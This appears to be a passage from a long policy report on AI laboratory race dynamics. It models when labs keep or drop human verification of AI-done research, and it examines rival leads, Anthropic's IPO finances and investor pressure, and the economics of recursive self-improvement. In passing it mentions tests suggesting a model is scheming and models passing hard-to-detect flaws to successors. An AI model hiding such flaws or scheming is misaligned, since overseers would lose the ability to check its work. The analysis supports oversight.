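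**When w is between 0.53 and 0.93,** A should do whatever it expects B to do. Both verifying and both deferring are stable outcomes. At w = 0.7, A gets 0.81 if both verify and 0.64 if both defer, but only 0.57 if it verifies while B defers. If a laboratory in this range defers early, it does so because it fears its rival will, and good evidence that the rival is verifying would change its decision. At w = 0.7, it should verify if it thinks there is at least a 51% chance that its rival will. That threshold is 78% at w = 0.6 and 7% at w = 0.9.

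When w is above 0.93, A should verify regardless of what B does. A values a rival's safe win nearly as much as its own, so it would rather lose the race than win it dangerously.

The first of these ranges is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their position this way, and that neither will slow down without some assurance about the other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that description and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the risk. In the two-laboratory example, wanting assurance is a sign of the middle range, because in a true prisoner's dilemma a laboratory would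 do better by defecting even if it had that assurance.

People in the same laboratory may also be in different ranges. For someone who takes catastrophe to mean human extinction, w should be close to 1, unless a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction. But for an investor who counts only the company's profits, a rival's victory and a catastrophe could both make the shares worthless, so w would be near 0.

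Public statements don't settle which range of w applies. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer, "I think so", and also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreeing. But at every value of w, laboratories do better when both verify than when both defer, so even a laboratory that would defer while its rival verified could honestly give that answer. A better question would be whether a laboratory would keep its own checks if its rivals had already committed to theirs.

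The 90% matters as much as w. If deferring early raises a laboratory's chance of beating a verifier from 50% to only 60%, verifying is the better choice even for a laboratory that cares only about winning.

| Chance that an early deferrer beats a verifier | Deferring is always better for w below | Verifying is always better for w above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | no value | any value |
| 70% | 0.26 | 0.60 |
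| 80% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.93 |

At today's roughly twofold speedup, dropping the checks would probably not help a laboratory enough to turn an even race into a 90% chance of winning. At a twentyfold speedup, a laboratory that dropped its checks could work more than three times as fast as a rival that kept them, and a 90% chance of winning is plausible. A laboratory that says today that its rivals leave it no choice but to defer to its AI researchers is probably exaggerating, but the claim could be true within a few years.

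The two boundaries also depend on how risky the laboratories think early deferral is. If they believe it ends in catastrophe only 10% of the time, the boundaries rise from 0.53 and 0.93 to 0.88 and 0.99. So a laboratory that trusts its AI researchers too much will defer in nearly the same circumstances as one that is very afraid of its rival. An assessor can't tell from the decision alone whether the cause is too much trust or fear, and has to ask for the estimates behind it.

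### What the 2026 models add

In the two-laboratory example, both laboratories are bound to race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which the number of firms can vary. Each firm divides scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level). When the same pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe once a firm succeeds is higher.

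They also find that above a critical number of firms, the race continues even though reaching general AI has a negative expected value for the firms in it. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 40, and the risk of catastrophe is 25%. Reaching general AI is then worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 on average, even to the winner. But if a rival will go ahead anyway, a firm that drops out still faces the expected loss of 10 and gives up its chance of the prize. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which players deploy early at an expected loss because only the first gets the prize.

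This would explain how a company's leaders can sincerely warn of catastrophe and still build as fast as they can. It also means that a laboratory's decision to stay in the race is poor evidence that it thinks the race is safe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go more slowly, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. In the two-laboratory example, this works in the middle range of w. At w = 0.7, if A commits to verifying, B's best reply is to verify as well, and both get 0.81 instead of the 0.64 they would get by deferring. At w = 0.3, B would defer anyway, and A's result would fall from 0.49 to 0.30. The example leaves open whether a laboratory could make such a commitment believable.

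*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months if the laboratories race, but 69 months if a common rule makes them all devote the same share of computing power to research, with that share chosen for their joint benefit. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring.

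Gan also separates two reasons for racing. A laboratory wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule disappears. That share depends on the order of removal, and the average over both orders is 65%. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25%, the average falls to 44%.

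These percentages probably reflect the model more than the laboratories. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capabilities research, and then found that the contest explained most of the racing. Real laboratories might race just as fast because they think the danger is small. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no strength of contest in his model produces the speed he assumed. To estimate how much of a laboratory's haste comes from its rivals, one would first need to know how much danger its leaders think they are in.

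Other models let firms watch and respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and at high levels only restraint is. These are the same three outcomes as in the two-laboratory example, but here the firms care only about profit, and a greater shared danger is enough to move them from racing to restraint. Faster safety progress also helps, but racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research almost keeps pace with the fastest possible development.

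In that model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival can respond. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic already relies on models it has not released.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists, models how trust affects a race between two firms. Each firm prefers to stop if the other does, but hears about a stop only after a delay and suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from this that avoiding disaster depends on firms' ability to trust one another.

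Faster detection of a rival's stop can also do harm at first, because a firm that will hear quickly that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the news before it stops itself. If both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. Armstrong and colleagues found a different danger, that a team cut its precautions when it knew a rival was close. A laboratory could reasonably support sharing evidence about its checks while opposing publication of everything it knows about its capabilities.

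A laboratory could also try to slow the race by warning its rivals. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, an ICML paper from 2026, describes two laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger, that decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. If a laboratory's tests suggest that its model is scheming, a rival may suspect it of exaggerating the result to make others slow down. A laboratory that publishes only its most frightening results gives its rivals more reason to discount them all. Fear of losing their place can also lead laboratories to set the level of risk at which they would act so high that even a compelling warning doesn't lead to joint action.

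According to the paper, rivals believe a warning most when they are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. A laboratory that has almost finished running the same test on a similar model has little need to rely on the other's word. But such a rival also has the best chance of overtaking a laboratory that slows down, so the warnings most likely to persuade are those between the laboratories that fear each other most.

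### What the measured leads allow

By the 2013 model's formula, a leader can take more safety precautions the longer its lead, so the length of real leads matters. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) puts the gap between leading American laboratories at "a few months" and their lead over Chinese ones at six to twelve months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag by about four months.

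If verification adds six weeks to each new model, a laboratory that trains three models a year loses about four months a year to a rival that checks nothing. That could use up its whole lead over another American laboratory, though by ChinaTalk's estimate it would still be ahead of Chinese ones. If the rival spends four weeks per model on its own checks, the laboratory loses only six weeks a year, which is less than most leads of "a few months". The loss depends on how much longer the laboratory spends on verification than its rival does, so it needs to know the rival's practice before it can say that its own verification would take too long.

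These leads are estimated mostly from released models, and a company's unreleased models may put it further ahead or further behind. The estimates also measure different things. An open-weight developer that trails by four months on benchmarks may not be able to do everything the leading laboratory could do four months earlier, particularly if it tuned its model to the benchmarks.

First place on public rankings has passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic several times since 2024. A laboratory that falls behind has therefore usually been able to catch up, so losing first place does less damage than race models assume. Most of those models include only one race with one prize. The exception would be a lead that keeps growing because the leader's AI researchers speed up its research, and that possibility needs its own assessment.

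American and Chinese rivals also exert different kinds of pressure. American laboratories are close to one another in the race, but the staff of one have little obvious reason to think a safe win by another almost as bad as a catastrophe. China is further behind, but many American officials and executives would mind much more if it won. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", and that Amodei accepts that the lead over China limits how much democratic countries can slow down. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks democracies to keep that lead "as large as possible". An American laboratory may cite China as its reason for dropping checks because China is the more frightening rival, but other American laboratories are more likely to overtake it.

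### How a laboratory can overestimate its rivals

A laboratory may overestimate the pressure from a follower if it assumes that the follower would keep its speed when the leader slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories get much of their speed from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American laboratories have proved, and save computing power by not repeating those laboratories' failures. ChinaTalk estimates that without this they would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice the present gap. If American laboratories held back new models for an extra six months, the Chinese ones would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

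Slowing research inside American laboratories would shrink their lead more than delaying releases would, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect it to eliminate the lead. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect. China is also short of chips. The estimate depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American laboratories, which nobody can measure precisely. Chinese laboratories could also develop their own methods if they had nothing to copy.

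Treating the lead as a single number can also mislead. Anthropic's policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. Whether that is alarming depends on what the lead is for. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks how a small advantage in models would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a ChinAI newsletter whose author has been hearing since 2017 that general AI is two years away, objects to Anthropic's assumption that powerful AI would spread through a rival's armed forces almost immediately.

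Old false alarms are weak evidence about the present because AI systems are now measurably speeding up research at the laboratories that build them. The objection about spread is stronger. If a rival would need years to turn a better model into power over others, temporarily falling a few months behind is a much smaller loss, and w should be higher than a fearful laboratory assumes.

Laboratories can also misread one another's conduct. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, and in November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. A rival could conclude that Anthropic wanted others to slow down while it sped up, and perhaps also that it had dropped its checks. But the METR finding behind the report doesn't measure how well people check the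 work, and a laboratory can speed up by buying more computing power or building better verification tools. In the middle range of the two-laboratory example, a rival that wrongly concluded Anthropic had dropped its checks could defer early in response, and Anthropic would then have a good reason to do the same.

A laboratory can also underestimate its rivals. Laboratories keep their newest models private, so a rival may be closer than it appears from its released models, and a laboratory that misjudges this could lose its lead while it is still verifying its AI researchers' work. But it is easier to argue for speed inside a company, because everyone can see a rival's launch and the care the rival takes is mostly hidden. Companies that want export controls on their competitors, or looser rules for themselves, may also find it useful to describe those competitors as close.

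An assessor could ask a laboratory what it knows about its rivals' checks, and whether it would spend longer on verification if it learned that its rivals did. The laboratory's staff could also write down each quarter what they expect each rival to release and when, and later compare the list with what came out. If rivals are regularly slower than the staff predicted, the laboratory has had more time for verification than it thought.

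## Reading the pressure from investors and revenue

Even a laboratory whose rivals are far behind may feel short of time, because it has bills to pay and a share price to support. It agrees to pay for computing power years ahead, so it needs its revenue to keep growing. Customers move to whichever model is best, so revenue depends on frequent releases. Investors value the company on the assumption that this growth will continue, and staff who hold shares gain when it does. Managers who want the next model sooner could then cut the time people spend checking research done by AI. Company documents support most of the steps before that last one, but there is no public evidence that a laboratory has reduced its checks because of money.

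The most useful document is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, and about 93 of its 335 pages cover risk factors, meaning anything that could hurt shareholders. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes one of them, that safety work "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who accept no such limits. The blog techtrenches.dev, a critic of the company, quotes Anthropic's disclosure that it had "recently" delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic delayed this first stage of training because it wanted better protection against theft of the finished model. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause*, Anthropic added that such pauses could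 postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so they have more reason to list a remote danger than to leave it out. These passages show that Anthropic believes safety can cost it money, but not that the cost has changed any decision. Anthropic accepted the delay shortly before a huge share sale, which suggests that the cost did not deter it. But that delay was to prevent theft, and Anthropic might be less willing to wait for checks on its AI researchers' work.

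Anthropic comes closest to describing deferral in a passage on its use of AI in its own research. It warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also says that models could pass on to their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors therefore bought the shares knowing that verification might fall behind.

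OpenAI has no public equivalent. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This suggests that stock markets add pressure, though Altman may have had other reasons for waiting. Private companies also have investors to satisfy, as OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, announced in March, shows.

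### Computing power bought years ahead

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed about $900.9 billion to computing and infrastructure and expected to spend $451.6 billion of it before the end of 2030, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). Reports from October gave lower figures. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over ten years, about 80% of which Anthropic could not avoid paying. That 80% is roughly $414 billion, close to the $417 billion in Yeni Şafak's report, so the two figures probably describe the same contracts.

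If Anthropic spread the $451.6 billion evenly from October 2026, it would pay about $106 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic would therefore need about 56% more revenue to cover these contracts, before paying its staff. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, one contract, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of third-quarter revenue.

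Anthropic charges customers mostly by usage, while many of its own costs are fixed. It warns that slower growth could leave it short of cash and make a default more likely, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Costs can also change quickly. Extra spending on short-term computing turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a loss in the third, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

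But Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. At the end of September it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders were selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and its own part of the sale was worth about $79 billion before fees. Together these would cover two years of committed spending at the average rate, even without any revenue. Anthropic can therefore pay for a few more weeks of checking, and its bills explain haste much less well than they would at a laboratory with six months of cash.

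### Revenue that follows the newest model

According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old. That figure probably overstates how much revenue a delay would cost, because many customers who switch to a new model when it comes out would have kept paying for the old one if the release had been six weeks later.

The third quarter is better evidence that quality matters. Revenue rose about 47%, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), after growing by 145% in the previous quarter. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. It also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. The price cuts that year are another possible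 cause.

Suppose a delay to a model pushes back all of Anthropic's growth by the same length of time. If revenue is growing 47% a quarter, a six-week delay leaves revenue about 16% lower than it would have been, or $2.8 billion less in a quarter like the third quarter. A ten-day delay, as in the earlier example of a project's human checks, leaves it about 4% lower, or $700 million less. If only half the growth depends on new models, these losses are roughly halved. They could be larger if customers left for a rival and didn't come back.

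Managers would notice losses like these, but the losses could also be a reason to spend more on verification. At $1 million a year each, 1,000 extra reviewers would cost $250 million a quarter. If they cut the ten days of checking to five, they would save about $350 million in revenue, which is more than their cost. This assumes that the laboratory can find 1,000 competent reviewers and divide the work among them. Code review is fairly easy to divide, but extra reviewers help much less with conceptual arguments.

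### Shareholders who cannot vote for haste

Shareholders of a public company can usually pressure its managers by voting against them, but Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. They therefore can't dismiss Amodei for spending too long on verification or stop him from deferring to its AI researchers too early.

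Shareholders can still sell, which could lower the share price. That would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for computing power, and would make its employees poorer. A researcher with 20,000 shares would gain $320,000 if the price rose from $83 to $99. She also has a reason to prevent an error that might ruin the company, but the rewards for speed come sooner. The share price may rise when the next model comes out, while a flaw in the research behind it may not appear until after she has sold. If she is the reviewer holding up the release, she also knows that her colleagues own shares and may lose money from the delay.

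There is no evidence that this pressure has weakened a review at Anthropic. Some employees have pledged shares to charity, and thezvi explains that those pledges largely determine a separate class of employee votes on special matters. An employee who has given away most of her shares has less to gain if the share price rises, although she may still want her charity to receive more.

Business partners can also apply pressure without voting shares. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models, and their cloud platforms brought in 47% of its revenue in 2025, according to 24 Chasa. Both also develop their own models, which they could promote instead if Claude fell behind.

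The company also has a high valuation to protect. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO* gives Anthropic's last private valuation as $965 billion. Before the listing, Reuters reported that some current and prospective investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from $2 trillion, but those figures come from unnamed sources. At $1.5 trillion, a buyer would be paying about 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, which makes sense only if they expect much more growth.

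That growth could come without better models, since the current ones could win more customers. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic's valuation assumes that progress never stops, while its researchers ask for the option to pause. This is an inference from the price, and a buyer who expected a short pause could still pay the same price, because a pause of a few weeks has little effect on profits over several decades.

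### What happened when Anthropic announced a delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, according to techtrenches.dev. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports a rise of 8%, to $99. If investors punished laboratories for delays, the price would probably have fallen.

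However, MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay, and other traders could buy early to sell to them. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only seven days, so nobody knew how much their price normally moved. The October filing had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, which investors may already have allowed for. On the same day, Amodei proposed a law to slow all the leading laboratories, and OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence. Either announcement could have changed what investors thought of Anthropic's prospects.

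Even on a quiet day, the share price might not be a good guide to how investors view the delay. If they discount future profits by 10% a year, pushing every future profit back six weeks lowers the company's value today by only about 1.1%. That would be hard to see in a new share that can move 7% in a morning. The delay would matter much more if investors thought it would make Anthropic lose its place among the leaders, but one day's trading isn't enough to separate that fear from everything else that affects the price.

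The same calculation helps explain why quarterly reports could create pressure even if patient investors don't mind a delay. A six-week delay might reduce one quarter's revenue by 16% but the company's value by only 1.1%. Managers who worry about the quarter would skip checks that a long-term owner would be willing to pay for.

Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Comparing its shares with those of similar companies on the day it announced an extension would be a better test, provided no index change fell on the same day. Several announcements would be better still. Even then, the share price would show how investors feel about delay, but not whether they want people to stop checking AI research.

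### Whether safe practice pays for itself

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic chief executive Amodei, argues that competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He thinks the same sometimes happens with customers. Anthropic's revenue did grow about twelvefold in a year when it also held back its Mythos model for months.

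Amodei doesn't say how many candidates this persuaded or which practices spread, and he has an obvious interest in the argument. Revenue might have grown even faster without the delay. He also accepts that commercial pressure towards less safety is "very real" and that a leading company has more influence on others, although leading also speeds up the whole field.

The argument works best for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can read a safety policy, and a customer can notice when a model deletes the wrong files. Neither can see whether a reviewer understood the experiment she approved. So a laboratory could keep its reputation for safety while it reduced its checks on AI research, at least until an error became public. If outside assessors reported on those checks, candidates and customers could more easily reward the laboratories that kept them.

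### Pressure for speed and pressure for deferral

No investor has publicly asked a laboratory to stop checking its AI researchers' work. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic "is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI", which describes the company's request rather than the investors' demands. In June, PitchBook's analysts (2026) scored Anthropic on revenue quality, capital efficiency, computing independence, governance and how well it can keep rivals out. None of these directly measures how well staff check research. A laboratory that replaced reviewers with AI might score better on capital efficiency until something went wrong.

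The strongest link to deferral is in Anthropic's own plan. As thezvi reads the filing, the business depends on "closing the loop", or having AI systems build their more capable successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it can't do this. A laboratory could automate research and still spend heavily on checking it. But if human checks become the slowest step, as the earlier arithmetic suggests, managers will find it hard to keep their promise to investors without cutting those checks.

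Investors' interests also differ. Someone who owns shares only in Anthropic loses badly if Google wins, while an index fund that owns both companies loses less and so has less reason to want Anthropic to take risks to stay ahead. Index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares on 30 November because of the MSCI change, so those purchases don't show which approach to safety their managers prefer.

Better disclosure would help separate these pressures. Anthropic's draft prospectus included no figure for safety spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, although the company had said that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. That figure leaves out people's time and includes experiments unrelated to checking AI researchers. Hours of human checking per unit of AI research, reported quarterly, would be a more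 useful measure. If it fell while revenue targets rose, investors would have reason to ask why.

The share of staff on safety has a similar weakness. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic says it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. That is about 2% of the roughly 5,300 employees it had at the end of September. But some of them will protect models from theft, and the number doesn't show how many will read AI researchers' work.

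Laboratories could also publish how many days pass between the end of a model's training and its first use in research, and what staff checked in that time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. An assessor could compare the checks on that model with those on models Anthropic released when it wasn't selling shares. If the checks before the sale were shorter, and better tools didn't explain the difference, that would be the first direct evidence that financial pressure had shortened verification.

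## Judging how much a self-accelerating research loop adds

A laboratory that falls behind today can usually catch up, and a few weeks of lost sales will not ruin it. That might change if recursive self-improvement became possible, meaning that AI systems could build better AI systems with little or no human work, and those could then do the same. The laboratory that started first might extend its lead every month, and a rival that had spent those months checking its AI researchers' work might never catch up.

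In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Today the term usually means a speed-up so sharp that years of progress happen in months or less. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues that the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much smarter a machine becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, the process dies out.

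### How better models speed up research

Suppose a laboratory's AI researchers discover how to get the same performance from half the computing power. The laboratory can then run twice as many of them on the same chips, or use the saved computing power to train a better model. Either way, more research effort goes into finding the next improvement, which saves more computing power, and so on.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software because a laboratory can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The colleagues include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading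 company's computers could do the work of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

Whether a workforce that size would keep speeding up depends on how quickly it used up the easy discoveries. The economist Charles Jones published an equation for this in 1995 to describe innovation in general, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

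Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves. Let L be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their discoveries. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. If the number of human researchers is fixed, L stays the same while efficiency A grows, so progress slows. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

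AI researchers change this because their number can grow with A. If L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes A^(λ − β). If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, each doubling of efficiency speeds up progress by about 15%, because the doubled effort multiplies the rate of discovery by 1.74 while harder ideas divide it by 1.52. But if β is 1, with λ still at 0.8, harder ideas halve the rate of discovery, and each doubling slows progress by about 13%.

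Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which researchers usually write as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half.

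The equation can also show how much that timetable depends on its assumptions. If A starts growing at rate g, the pace rises by a factor of 1/(1 − (λ − β)gt) after t years, so it reaches ten times its starting value when (λ − β)gt = 0.9. The table sets λ to 1 and uses two published estimates of annual efficiency growth, threefold for the main stage of training and tenfold for the whole process of building a model.

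| r | What happens to the pace | Time to tenfold pace, starting at 3 times a year | Time to tenfold pace, starting at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | slows down | never | never |
| 1.0 | stays the same | never | never |
| 1.2 | speeds up | 4.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | speeds up | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 1.9 | speeds up | 1.7 years | 10 months |

On these assumptions, a timeline of a year and a half requires both the faster starting pace and an r of at least 1.35. If r is only slightly above 1, research still accelerates, but the acceleration could take most of a decade to matter much, which would give a laboratory time to check a great deal.

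### What could hold the loop back

Soon after the pace reaches ten times its starting value, the equation makes it infinite, which can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the problem to the time each trip around the loop takes. If each generation of AI researchers works twice as fast as the one before, and the first needs six months to build its successor, then the second needs three months, the third six weeks, and infinitely many generations fit into a year. If each generation also needs a three-month training run, the first four take 9, 6, 4.5 and 3.75 months, and none can take less than three. Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity only if the time per generation rapidly approaches zero.

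Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though a laboratory can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained. Requiring a waiting period before a new model may work on its successor would lengthen the loop.

The need to run experiments limits the loop, just as it limits the gain from dropping checks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other training whose results never went directly into a product. If AI researchers came up with a hundred times as many ideas but the laboratory could test only twice as many, it would benefit from picking better ones but would not move a hundred times as fast. Chan and colleagues think that software alone probably couldn't cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest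 models grow. Software alone might be enough if small experiments can predict what will work in a huge model. Nobody outside the laboratories has enough data to tell whether they can.

Better methods may also be useless without more chips to run them on. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals a laboratory's training computing power, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, where A is the quality of its methods. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Real progress seems to follow this pattern to some extent. One study in their review found that methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit huge models because they expected to have the chips, and might find methods that need fewer if chips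 ran short.

AI researchers may also be good at only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI cuts one of them to half a unit. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency nearly doubles and then stalls until the other step improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A laboratory could easily mistake one for the start of an explosion. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that picks apples, because several prominent researchers have observed that the agents have so far gathered only the low-hanging fruit.

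AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, so a laboratory could get much of the early speed-up without dropping any human checks. Later progress would increasingly wait for the work that takes people longest to judge, where laboratories are already most tempted to defer to the AI.

### What a three-month lead would buy

Suppose laboratory A is three months ahead of laboratory B and has just trained a model that can do most of A's research. If A uses the model at once and its research goes ten times faster, A will make thirty months of progress at the old pace before B has an equally good model. If research goes only 1.5 times faster, A will make 4.5 months of progress at the old pace.

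In both cases A is still three months ahead by the calendar, because once B's model works at ten times the old pace, B covers the same thirty months of progress in three. But the gap between the two laboratories' best models at any given time grows, and that could matter a lot if A could use its better models to win customers or gain a military advantage before B caught up.

Now suppose A stops research for six weeks to verify the model, which uses up half its lead.

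| Pace compared with before | Progress from a three-month lead | Progress lost to six weeks of verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.5 months | 2.25 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| 10 times | 30 months | 15 months |

A loses more than six times as much from the same six weeks at the highest pace as at the lowest. In November, METR assessed Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, which corresponds to the middle row.

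Checks that continue during research need a different calculation, which counts only the extra speed gained by dropping them. In the earlier example, human checks took ten days of a 100-day project. If AI researchers do the other ninety days of work nine times as fast, the project takes twenty days with checks and ten without. The laboratory therefore moves five times as fast as before with checks and ten times as fast without them. Over three months, it makes fifteen months of old-pace progress with checks and thirty without, so keeping them loses fifteen months of progress. A manager who compares the tenfold speed-up with the old pace overestimates this loss.

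Thirty months of progress in AI research may also matter less than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI itself, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. A loop could make models far better at optimising code without making them much better at biology or running a company. But they warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could create large gaps in power.

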